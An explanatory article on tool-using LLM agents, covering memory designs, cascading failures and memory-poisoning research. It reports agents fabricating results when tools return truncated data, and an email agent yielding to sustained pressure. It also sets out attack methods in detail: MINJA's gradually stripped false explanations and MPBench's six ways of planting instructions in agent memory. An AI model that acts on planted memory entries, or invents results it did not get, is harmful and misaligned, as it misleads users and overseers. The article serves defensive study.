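# Defences against cascading failures and memory poisoning in tool-using LLM agents, and what they cost in completed tasks

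## How tool-using agents work and what they remember

A tool-using LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. The program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model requests no more actions. Many agents also keep a memory, so something a user mentions on Monday can affect an answer on Friday.

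This design is vulnerable to two kinds of lasting failure. In a cascading failure, one error makes later errors more likely or larger. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into the agent's stored memory, where it changes what the agent does in later sessions. Developers defend against both mostly by limiting what an agent may store, recall, do and repeat. These limits also interfere with ordinary work, so anyone choosing a defence has to weigh its protection against the tasks it leaves unfinished.

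### One task from request to reply

For *Trojan Hippo*, a study of attacks on agent memory, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant with tools that read the whole inbox, search it by keyword, and send, reply to and forward messages. Suppose the user of such an assistant types, "Answer Dana's email about Thursday's meeting, and propose a time that suits me."

A surrounding program, the harness, first assembles all of the model's input, called the context: standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), a description of each tool, whatever the agent's memory supplies (here, say, a note that the user prefers mornings), and then the user's request. The model responds with a short structured request to run the email search for "Dana".

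The model cannot run the search itself. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, ordinary code performs the operation, and the output returns to the conversation. In the example, the harness searches the mailbox, adds Dana's message to the context and calls the model again. The model then requests a reply and supplies its text. The mail server times out, so the harness returns the error message as the result. The model requests the same reply again, and this time it goes through. The model then tells the user that Dana has been offered 9:30, and the loop ends because this response contains no tool request.

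A *turn* is one model response together with the tool calls it requests. The run above had four turns: the search, the failed reply, the repeated reply and the closing sentence. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts turns the same way, but the turn cap it documents excludes the final, text-only turn. An *attempt* is one try at a tool call or a whole task. Any attempt after the first is a retry, such as the second reply to Dana. A *session* is the whole conversation or task run. The harness discards the context when the session ends, but a developer can save the transcript and resume the session later.

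The harness can also stop the loop early. Anthropic's toolkit limits turns or spending only if the developer sets a limit. Popular agent frameworks commonly stop at 5 to 20 tool calls per user request, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on extracting data from agents' memories. Piet and colleagues allowed their assistant 50 steps and ten minutes.

The model retains nothing between calls, so with each call the harness resends the original messages and every response and tool result so far. If the search had turned up the wrong Dana, her message would be in the input of every later call, which is one way an error can spread through a task. The context also keeps growing, and a model can accept only a limited amount of text. Near that limit, Anthropic's harness uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Specific instructions from early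 in the conversation may be lost.

In an illustrative example from *CLAWVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026), an agent is 40 turns into a morning of email triage, calendar conflicts and smart-home settings when a summary keeps its overall goal but drops the plan's current step. The agent then queries calendars it has already checked and starts again from step 1 of a plan it had completed through step 5. The paper also cites public bug reports of rules and constraints that vanished after a summary.

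### Four kinds of memory

An assistant that someone uses for months needs to retain information after a session ends and its context disappears. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) credits memory with turning a stateless text generator into an adaptive agent. Memory designs differ considerably. Piet and colleagues gave the same email assistant four common designs, one at a time, and their versions are specific enough to show what each stores and when the harness writes and reads it.

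The simplest is a **sliding window**, which carries the past conversation itself forward and has no separate store. The harness writes by appending each new message to the history and reads by sending the model as much of that history as fits. When the history outgrows the context, the harness cuts the oldest text first, a rule that *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey of agent memory, classes as first in, first out. Because only age determines what is cut, a dietary restriction from the first week is lost before small talk from last night.

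**Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** stores old conversations outside the context and searches them for relevant passages. In the version that Piet and colleagues tested, the harness cuts user and assistant messages into chunks of 512 characters. It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and indexes it without judging whether the chunk is worth keeping. Whenever the user sends a message, the harness uses it as a query and inserts the eight most similar chunks before it. Other agents search more often. In the design that *Isolated but Exposed* describes, the harness searches memory on every pass through the loop and can use the latest tool response as the query, so a web page or email the agent has just read can determine which memories are retrieved.

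The third kind stores **extracted facts**. The best-known example is Mem0, an open-source memory system. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps that follow each new pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. First, a separate model call takes the pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and returns candidate facts, such as "the user is vegetarian". Second, the system fetches the ten stored facts most similar to each candidate, and a model chooses whether to add the candidate, use it to update a stored fact, delete a stored fact that it contradicts, or do nothing. Piet and colleagues had the harness read the store at each user message and insert the ten facts most similar to that message.

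That description is out of date on one point that matters for both kinds of failure. According to Mem0's package page, a new algorithm from April 2026 makes one model call and only adds facts, so the system no longer overwrites or deletes anything at this stage. According to Mem0's website, the system also now records the agent's own statements as facts, alongside the user's. Unused memories rank lower over time but stay in the store. A correction that might once have replaced a mistaken entry is therefore now stored beside it, and the lookup has to retrieve the right one. A claim that the agent repeated from someone's email can also be stored as a fact.

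In the fourth kind, an **explicit list**, the model writes memory by calling a tool, just as it does to send an email. In *Trojan Hippo*, the system prompt instructs the model to update the list when the user asks it to remember, store or save something, and the harness inserts the entire list into the system prompt each time the user sends a message. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a variant in which the model uses tool calls to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way, on the assumption that the context might be reset at any moment. The developer's own code executes each of these operations and can check, shorten or reject a write.

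Users can read memories kept as an explicit list, but Piet and colleagues point out that the indexes behind RAG and similar stores generally offer nothing comparable to inspect. Commercial products mix the designs. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude combines a RAG search over past chats with a set of saved topics that it writes during conversations. Users can view, edit and delete these topics, but deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

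Memory helped the assistant built by Piet and colleagues complete more tasks when they tested it on seven types of ordinary email and memory work, with no attack under way. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average success rate was 18% without memory, 74% with the explicit list, 86% with the sliding window, 94% with Mem0 and 99% with RAG. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 14% without memory to between 62% and 99% with it. The gap is partly due to the choice of task types, which were meant to exercise an assistant that has a memory. An agent without one scores near zero on the types that require recall across sessions.

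Preserving information also helps within a long task. Rafique and Bindschaedler built a harness layer that guarantees certain information, such as constraints and the current step of a plan, survives compaction. In replays of 30 tasks under their tightest context limit, every task succeeded with the layer, compared with 76.7% with a carefully tuned conventional setup.

### Prompt injection

All four kinds of memory end up as text in the context, next to the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools returned. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that an application will pass to a model, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL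 injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. Developers can prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which pass user input to the database in a form that it never interprets as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because they don't separate instructions from data internally and only predict the next token from all the text so far. Marking untrusted passages with delimiters and role labels helps but creates no hard boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggest why. A model's internal signals for who is speaking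 followed the style of a passage more closely than its labels, and the roles could still be identified from these signals after the researchers removed the labels.

Dana's message, or a stranger's message returned by the same search, can therefore affect the email assistant beyond the information about Thursday. Without memory, any harm from such a text ends with the session. An agent that can store what it reads may carry the text into later sessions, and an honest mistake, such as a wrong date copied from an old thread, can persist in the same way. Developers cannot simply remove the memory, because the agent also needs it to finish long tasks.

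### Where a limit can act

If the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the stronger protections have to sit outside it. David C favours deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do over attempts to keep malicious text from reaching the model. The harness is the natural place for these safeguards because every tool call and memory operation passes through it. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, lets developers attach hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run before or after a tool call. Hooks run outside the model's context, so text in an email cannot rewrite them. If a hook rejects a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

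The task of answering Dana offers five places to put such a limit.

| Point | In the email task | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a write | The agent is about to store something from Dana's message | Refuse the write, shorten it or label it with its origin |
| At a read | Memory supplies notes for a new request | Check or filter the notes before they enter the context |
| Before a tool call | The model requests the reply | Block the call, count it against a cap or ask the user to approve it |
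| Before a retry | The mail server has timed out and the model requests the reply again | Refuse the retry, or clear the failed attempt from the context first |
| After a failure | The reply has gone out with the wrong date | Detect the error, undo what it can and stop the mistake from reaching memory |

A retry after a timeout may send Dana the same message twice, because the first reply may have arrived anyway. After a failure, the harness can delete a bad memory entry but cannot recall an email it has already sent.

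The attack that Piet and colleagues studied works only if planted text gets into memory, is retrieved in a later session and then triggers an outgoing message. A defence that reliably stops any one of these steps defeats the attack. A developer can therefore choose the step where blocking interferes least with legitimate tasks, though blocking any of them interferes somewhat. Refusing to store anything from the inbox, for example, also loses Dana's new phone number. David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Dana has no right to send mail from the user's account, so a harness that applied the rule strictly would let the assistant read her message but refuse to send the reply, which was all the user had asked for.

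## What a cascading failure is and how one error grows

Suppose an agent is scheduling a meeting with Dana, and its email search returns an old message from her about a different Thursday. The agent doesn't notice, so it checks the calendar for the wrong date, offers Dana a time on that date and then books the meeting. All three steps go wrong because the agent relied on the old message. A cascading failure can stay within a single task or spread across several agents. Calling a failure a cascade means claiming that the first error caused the later ones, which can be tested by rerunning the task with the first error corrected and everything else unchanged. If the later errors disappear or shrink, they were part of a cascade.

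The software security non-profit OWASP (2025) lists cascading failures as entry ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a guide to the entry by the security vendor Adversa AI, OWASP's wording concerns how a fault spreads and grows across agents, sessions or workflows, not where it came from. The guide contrasts this with conventional software, where a bug may crash one service but circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component, keep the damage local. Agents communicate in ordinary language, so one agent's malformed output can become the next one's input.

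### Three things that look like a cascade

An agent can fail at long tasks even if its errors are independent, because a longer task gives it more chances to make one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time regardless of earlier steps, and the task needs every step to succeed, the chance of completing *T* steps is 0.99^*T*, which is about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100.

We can model a cascade by keeping the chance of a first error at 1% per step but raising the error rate to 10% for every step after that error. Over 50 steps, the two cases compare as follows.

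| | Independent errors | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no error | 61% | 61% |
| Average number of errors in a run that has any | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Runs with at most one error | 91% | 67% |

The cascade doesn't change the share of flawless runs, because the higher error rate applies only after something has gone wrong. On tasks where any error means failure, the success rate would therefore be the same with or without the cascade. The cascade matters when someone can repair mistakes. If a final review can fix one error but not two, 91% of the independent runs succeed, compared with 67% of the cascading ones.

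A hard task also produces errors in clusters. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 20%, the average rate is 10.5%. Immediately after an error the rate is 19%, because the task is probably a hard one. Correcting the first error would not make the second less likely. To distinguish this from a cascade, researchers have to change the agent's history while keeping the task the same. Experiments that insert an error are therefore better evidence of cascades than counts of failures in ordinary runs.

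A failure is an attack if someone deliberately caused the first error, and it is also a cascade if that error leads to others. An email that tricks an agent into forwarding one message is an attack without a cascade. The same email could start a cascade if the agent built a plan on its false claims, and so could an honest typo. Repeated pressure is harder to classify. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an email agent that refused a series of requests and then gave in under sustained emotional pressure. They class this as an accumulation of errors in the agent's history, but the earlier refusals were correct, so there was no first error to spread. The incident is better described as an attack that worked by repetition.

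### A model's own errors in its context

Because the harness resends the history with every call, the model reads its earlier mistakes before each new step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. The task, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes it, required no planning, only looking up a number in a dictionary and adding it to a running sum each turn. The 2025 paper controlled the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose.

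The comparison kept the position in the task fixed and varied the earlier errors, so a longer context or harder work cannot explain the result. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. A long context also lowered accuracy by itself, though less in larger models. Larger size did not reduce the effect of a model's own errors, and among models that answered without first reasoning in text, the larger ones were more affected.

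Reasoning seems to reduce self-conditioning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the effect disappears in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters when they run in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering. The result comes from tests on lookups and addition, so it may not carry over to problems where an earlier wrong answer looks more convincing.

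*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested harder problems, including some with newer commercial models. It compared a model's accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers in the context, presented as the model's own earlier turns. A high rank correlation between the two conditions means that the problems that were easiest with a clean context mostly stayed the easiest. On spatial-reasoning problems with two wrong answers in the context, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.13, too low to distinguish from zero. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model tested on graduate-level science questions, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong answers to about zero after ten. A model that reliably solves a problem with a clean context can therefore still get it wrong once the context contains errors. The correlations don't show how many more answers were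 wrong.

### Faulty tool data

The first error often comes from a tool. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools and recorded how agents responded. Their testbed has eight tools, including file access, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and 30 tasks that each need a minimum of two to seven tool calls. The researchers can apply nine types of fault to a chosen call. Some faults, such as a timeout, clear half the time on a retry, while others, such as a denied permission, never clear. Each task has a known correct answer and another way to reach it.

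Four agents went through 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
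| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The share of correct answers doesn't show this difference, which matters because a wrong figure stated with confidence does more harm than an admission that a file would not open.

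Fabrication was most common when a tool returned truncated but plausible data, occurring in 38.3% of those runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a revenue table and reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but both explained little of the variation in fabrication, about 6% for the type of fault and about 4% for the model.

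In the experiment, on faults that never clear, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once invented an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times. One might expect the opposite, since misleading attempts build up in the context with each failed retry. Truncated data arrives without an error message, so nothing prompts a retry. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting faulty data when it first arrives and building an answer on it.

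The retry counts alone are weak support for this explanation, because the agents determined how often to retry, and a cautious agent may both retry more and fabricate less. A further experiment addressed this problem by keeping the tool, the task and the point of failure fixed and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. The content of the result therefore affected how often agents fabricated, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

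Written reasoning gave some protection here too. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not lower it for truncated data, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. A second model that monitored the agent also helped least with truncated data.

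*AgentCheck* (2026), which tested five agent configurations against twelve types of fault, found a similar divide. Depending on the fault, agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed outright, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data without an error. Larger models may not help. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which altered tool responses sent over the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), concludes that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

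Such results also depend on which faults a retry can fix in the benchmark. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats a partial response as recoverable, so an agent that asks again may get the whole result. In Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, the data stays degraded on every retry, and the agent has to find another source or admit the gap.

### How far one fault spreads

*AgentChaos*, a fault-injection toolkit, introduces errors on the model's side of the loop. It intercepts the model's responses before they reach the agent program and replaces them with error messages, empty replies, cut-off text or garbled characters. Its developers tested it on five systems, four of which combine several roles or agents to write code and answer questions. Pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, fell by up to 50 percentage points. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026)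 also cites this result.

The size of the drop depended heavily on how the system passed work between agents. In MapCoder, a planner passes its plan to a coder, which passes its program to a debugger. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder lost 34 to 49 points, depending on the benchmark. EvoMAC, whose agents work in repeated rounds, lost 14 to 18 points on the same benchmarks with the same model. Repeated rounds give agents a chance to replace a bad result that a pipeline would carry into the next stage.

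*AgentChaos* reports even larger drops, up to 62% for MapCoder, when the researchers injected faults persistently. Those runs are poor evidence of a cascade because the researchers kept adding errors from outside. Tests with a single fault are more informative. In pipeline systems, one early fault lowered pass@1 by as much as 84%, and the position of the fault mattered more than in other designs. This is what one would expect if later stages build on the damaged one.

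The most harmful faults were inconspicuous. Truncated and empty responses passed through the systems undetected, and existing diagnostic methods correctly identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases. Kaynar and colleagues had cut off a tool's data, while *AgentChaos* cuts off a model's reply, but in both cases the truncation caused harm because what remained looked usable.

### Decay over long tasks

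Experiments that insert faults can show that errors spread, but not how often they spread in ordinary work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for signs of spreading errors in 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models. They sorted 396 tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

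They then compared this decline with what independent errors would produce. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones and errors are independent, it should have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute gaps like this to agents that persist in an error once they have made it.

The rest of their results give that explanation little support. When the same calculation is applied to the reported success rates of all ten models, eight do better on long tasks than it predicts. DeepSeek V3, for instance, was predicted to fall from 92.9% to 74% but fell only to 84.8%. Average success even rose slightly between the two longest groups of tasks, from 50.5% to 52.1%. The factor of four is also uncertain. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need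 only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of similar length needs 15 to 25.

In the study, more runs also ended before the first subtask was complete as tasks got longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% to 25%. An early error could have spoiled the rest of the run, but it could just as well be that long tasks are harder to start. The size of the decline depended heavily on the type of work. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The study shows that reliability tends to fall on longer tasks, but it can't attribute this to cascades because it didn't measure whether one error in a run caused the next.

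Wang and colleagues lengthened web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks step by step and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. A language model labelled the failures using seven overlapping categories. One of these, history error accumulation, is close to a cascade. In a typical example, a command fails without an error message and the agent issues further commands that depend on it.

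Wang and colleagues single out planning errors and forgotten constraints as the dominant failures. Some of these start cascades, since a bad early plan affects everything that follows, but an agent that forgets late in a task that it may only buy new items can make its one mistake at the checkout. On 40 runs, the labelling model agreed well with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and two human experts agreed somewhat less well with each other (0.61). The labels are based on reading transcripts, so the cause of a failure remains a judgement unless someone corrects the first error and reruns the task.

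### When every later step is correct

The definition is hardest to apply when a tool returns a wrong but plausible result and the agent makes no further mistake. Wang and colleagues give the example of an intermediate database table that wrongly includes deleted records, so every later analysis that reuses it comes out too high. A benchmark in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deliberately creates similar situations. An agent queries a server for the number of records that passed quality control and come from tumours. The server drops the tumour condition, counts every record that passed quality control and returns that number with the usual success code.

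Every later result that depends on the bad number is factually wrong, even if the agent adds, compares and summarises the numbers it received perfectly. Judging each later step only by its input would count just one error. The correction test supports judging by the facts, because restoring the missing condition makes the later results right without any other change. A case like this therefore counts as a cascade once the agent has built at least one further result or action on the bad data. If the agent only passes the wrong number on to the user, it has repeated one error, which is not a cascade.

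The two routes call for different defences. In self-conditioning, the model makes new mistakes, so checking each step can catch them, and removing earlier failures from the context may prevent some. When the agent correctly processes bad data, checking its later work won't reveal the error. Someone has to compare the original result with something else, such as the expected number of rows, a second source or related counts that must add up. Even counts that add up can be wrong, because one fault in the benchmark makes the server's answers false but consistent with one another.

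## What memory poisoning is and how it reaches later sessions

A stranger's email might tell an assistant that its user wants every outgoing invoice forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory that believes the email may misdirect one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a user preference and keep misdirecting invoices long after the email has left its context. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows poisoned text through agents' memories.

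Memory poisoning works only if the attacker's text gets into persistent memory, the harness retrieves it in a later session, and the agent acts on it. A false preference, for example, does no harm if the memory system discards it, if it isn't retrieved because the user asks about other things, or if the model ignores it.

Researchers count these steps differently. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call an attack successful once the text is in memory, and measure its later effect separately. *MemSecBench* (2026) requires every step and excludes cases where the researchers put the text into the store themselves. Yang and colleagues report each step but leave out the agent's actions in the session where it first reads the text.

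Differences in what papers measure can make the same attack look strong or weak. If 60% of attempts get text into memory and half of those entries later change what the agent does, the whole attack succeeds 30% of the time, but a paper could accurately report 60%, 50% or 30%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading a figure like the 50%, which covers only entries already in memory, as the success rate of the whole attack. That mistake would be easy to make with *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which reports an average injection rate of 66.9% and an attack success rate of 81.7% on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attack that works through memory can't succeed more often than it gets into memory, so the two figures can't both be shares of all attempts.

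### Related failures

Memory poisoning often begins with a prompt injection, because the attacker has to get the agent to store something. The harm comes in later sessions, when the injected text is no longer in the context, so a test that ends with the first session can't detect it.

Much of the earlier research concerned collections of documents that an agent searches but never changes, such as a company's manuals. An attacker who slips a false page into the collection can affect every answer that draws on it, but deleting the page removes the problem. Memory holds the agent's own copy, often reworded, so deleting the stranger's email leaves the false preference in place. In MemoryDojo, the memory system also stores a record of each session when it ends, so an agent that has followed a poisoned memory may write a new entry with the same instruction in it. Deleting the original entry then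 leaves the new one in place. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from persistence, in which the original entry keeps coming back.

Agents also store accidental errors. In a February report on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as the work of an external actor, which excludes such errors. If the agent that totalled half a revenue table for Kaynar and colleagues had stored its result, the wrong figure could have gone through the same three steps as an attacker's text. Defences against attackers could easily miss it, because a filter for hostile instructions would find none and a rule against storing text from outside sources wouldn't cover a figure from the company's own files.

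### Who the attacker is

The most powerful attacker can edit the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, as putting malicious records there directly. Results from such an attack show how often the agent retrieves and follows a malicious record, but not whether an attacker without that access could get one into memory.

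Dong and colleagues study an attacker who can only use the agent as any other user would. This attacker can harm other people only if the agent stores everyone's queries in one shared memory, as it might in a hospital where all the staff use it. Separate memories would confine the damage to the attacker's own account, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could hijack another user's account.

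Other studies give the attacker even less access. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can write a web page, document or email that the agent will read, but who can't see or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. Yang and colleagues let the attacker add text to a single tool result and do nothing further.

An attack's success rate therefore applies only to agents that face the same kind of attacker. If an attack requires editing the memory store, its success rate is little evidence of what a stranger could do to an email assistant. Nor does a low success rate for strangers show that an agent is safe from colleagues who share it. The attacker's access also determines which defences are relevant. Separate memories for each user would stop a malicious colleague, but a malicious email could still poison the memory of the user who receives it. A ban on storing text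 from emails would prevent that, but would leave a shared memory open to colleagues.

### MINJA and its re-test

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, targets agents that store each query with the reasoning used to answer it. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples. In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

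The attacker can't write a record that does this but can lead the agent to write one. They ask an ordinary question about the first patient and attach a false explanation that points to the second. The agent stores the question with its own misdirected reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions while gradually removing the explanation, and the agent still turns to the second patient because its earlier records serve as examples. By the end, the memory contains a normal-looking question paired with the wrong reasoning, and a clinician's real question is likely to retrieve that record.

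Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, one each for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. They mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 unrelated ones from other users. On average, the agent produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries and later for 76.8% of the victims' queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% for one set of medical records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o, and exceeded 70% in three of the six combinations of agent, model and dataset. Except on the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, accuracy on other people's queries hardly changed, so users who weren't targeted would have had little reason to suspect anything.

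In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested the attack on a medical agent with and without legitimate records already in its memory. They used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the false explanation. When memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

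The attack failed at different steps in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to about 26%. With Llama, the rate stayed near 100%, but the agent stopped using the injected false claim to answer the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the correct examples retrieved alongside the claim kept the model from following it.

Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference, but retrieving more records raised the attack's success rate. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 6% with three retrieved records to 20% with five and 38% with ten. For Llama, it rose from zero to 13% and 27%. With six legitimate records and four attack queries, retrieving ten records could return everything in memory.

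The experiment by Sunil and colleagues is too small to establish their conclusion that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a hospital system with millions of records. Their attacker sent two to four queries, compared with 10 or 15 in the original study. Their agent judged similarity by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one query into another. By that measure, a short question about a patient is closer to other short questions about the same patient than to one with a false explanation attached.

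The original study found a similar effect on only one of three datasets. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of unrelated queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but stayed above 80% on the other set and above 96% for shopping. They attribute the drop to the first set's queries, which were short and similar across patients, so harmless records competed with the malicious ones. The number of legitimate records may therefore matter less than how closely they match the victim's question, in which case patients with long histories would be better protected than new ones.

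### MPBench and attacks from outside

For attackers who only write something the agent reads, the broadest evidence comes from MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built from 3,240 attack cases. They began by identifying four ways, or write channels, by which text enters an agent's memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The system prompt has a standing rule, such as to save relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies.
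- The harness summarises a long conversation and keeps the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a skill, a stored procedure for similar tasks.

They then listed nine vulnerabilities that let attackers use these channels. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the developer's prompts, where the rule on what to save is vague and the summarising instructions don't distinguish trusted from untrusted text. The other five are in the system around the model. Nothing checks an entry before the harness stores it, text from every source shares one context, and an outsider can force a summary by supplying a long text. Nothing inspects new skills either, and an agent that revises its own skills may treat every run without an error as proof that a planted step belongs there.

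Dash and colleagues derived six classes of attack from these vulnerabilities and tried them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, a separate model checked whether the attacker's instruction was in memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the agent followed the instruction. The share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps is the rate at which instructions were stored multiplied by the rate at which agents followed the stored ones.

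| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| A command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A false fact that fits the rule on what to save | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
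| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A task that the agent turns into a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 5% | 67% | 43% |

HERMES stored the attacker's text about twice as often as OpenClaw but completed the attack about eight times as often. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's design. It saves more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, so an outsider can easily trigger a write. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool, and many of its poisoned entries had no effect in the follow-up session.

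The study concludes that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Both agents used the same model, so the model doesn't explain the difference, but the agents differ in several other ways, and the researchers didn't vary these one at a time. Sunil and colleagues varied retrieval alone, and their results are consistent with that conclusion. MemoryDojo isolates the effect of the memory system by giving an agent the same series of tasks with five different ones, including Mem0. All five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to each memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

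MPBench's rates are hard to apply elsewhere. In cases involving email, Slack or web pages, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The follow-up question was always related to the planted text, so the rates don't measure how often a user would ask such a question. Results also vary considerably with the model and the attack. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports an average injection rate of 73.7% on OpenClaw, more than twice the rate in MPBench.

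### What prompt-injection filters miss

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. CommandSans caught 52.3% of the attacks but flagged 45% of the harmless examples, while DataFilter caught 23% and flagged 53.3%. An agent that rejected everything flagged by either one of these would lose about half of its legitimate material. PIGuard rarely flagged harmless examples but caught only 38.3% of the attacks.

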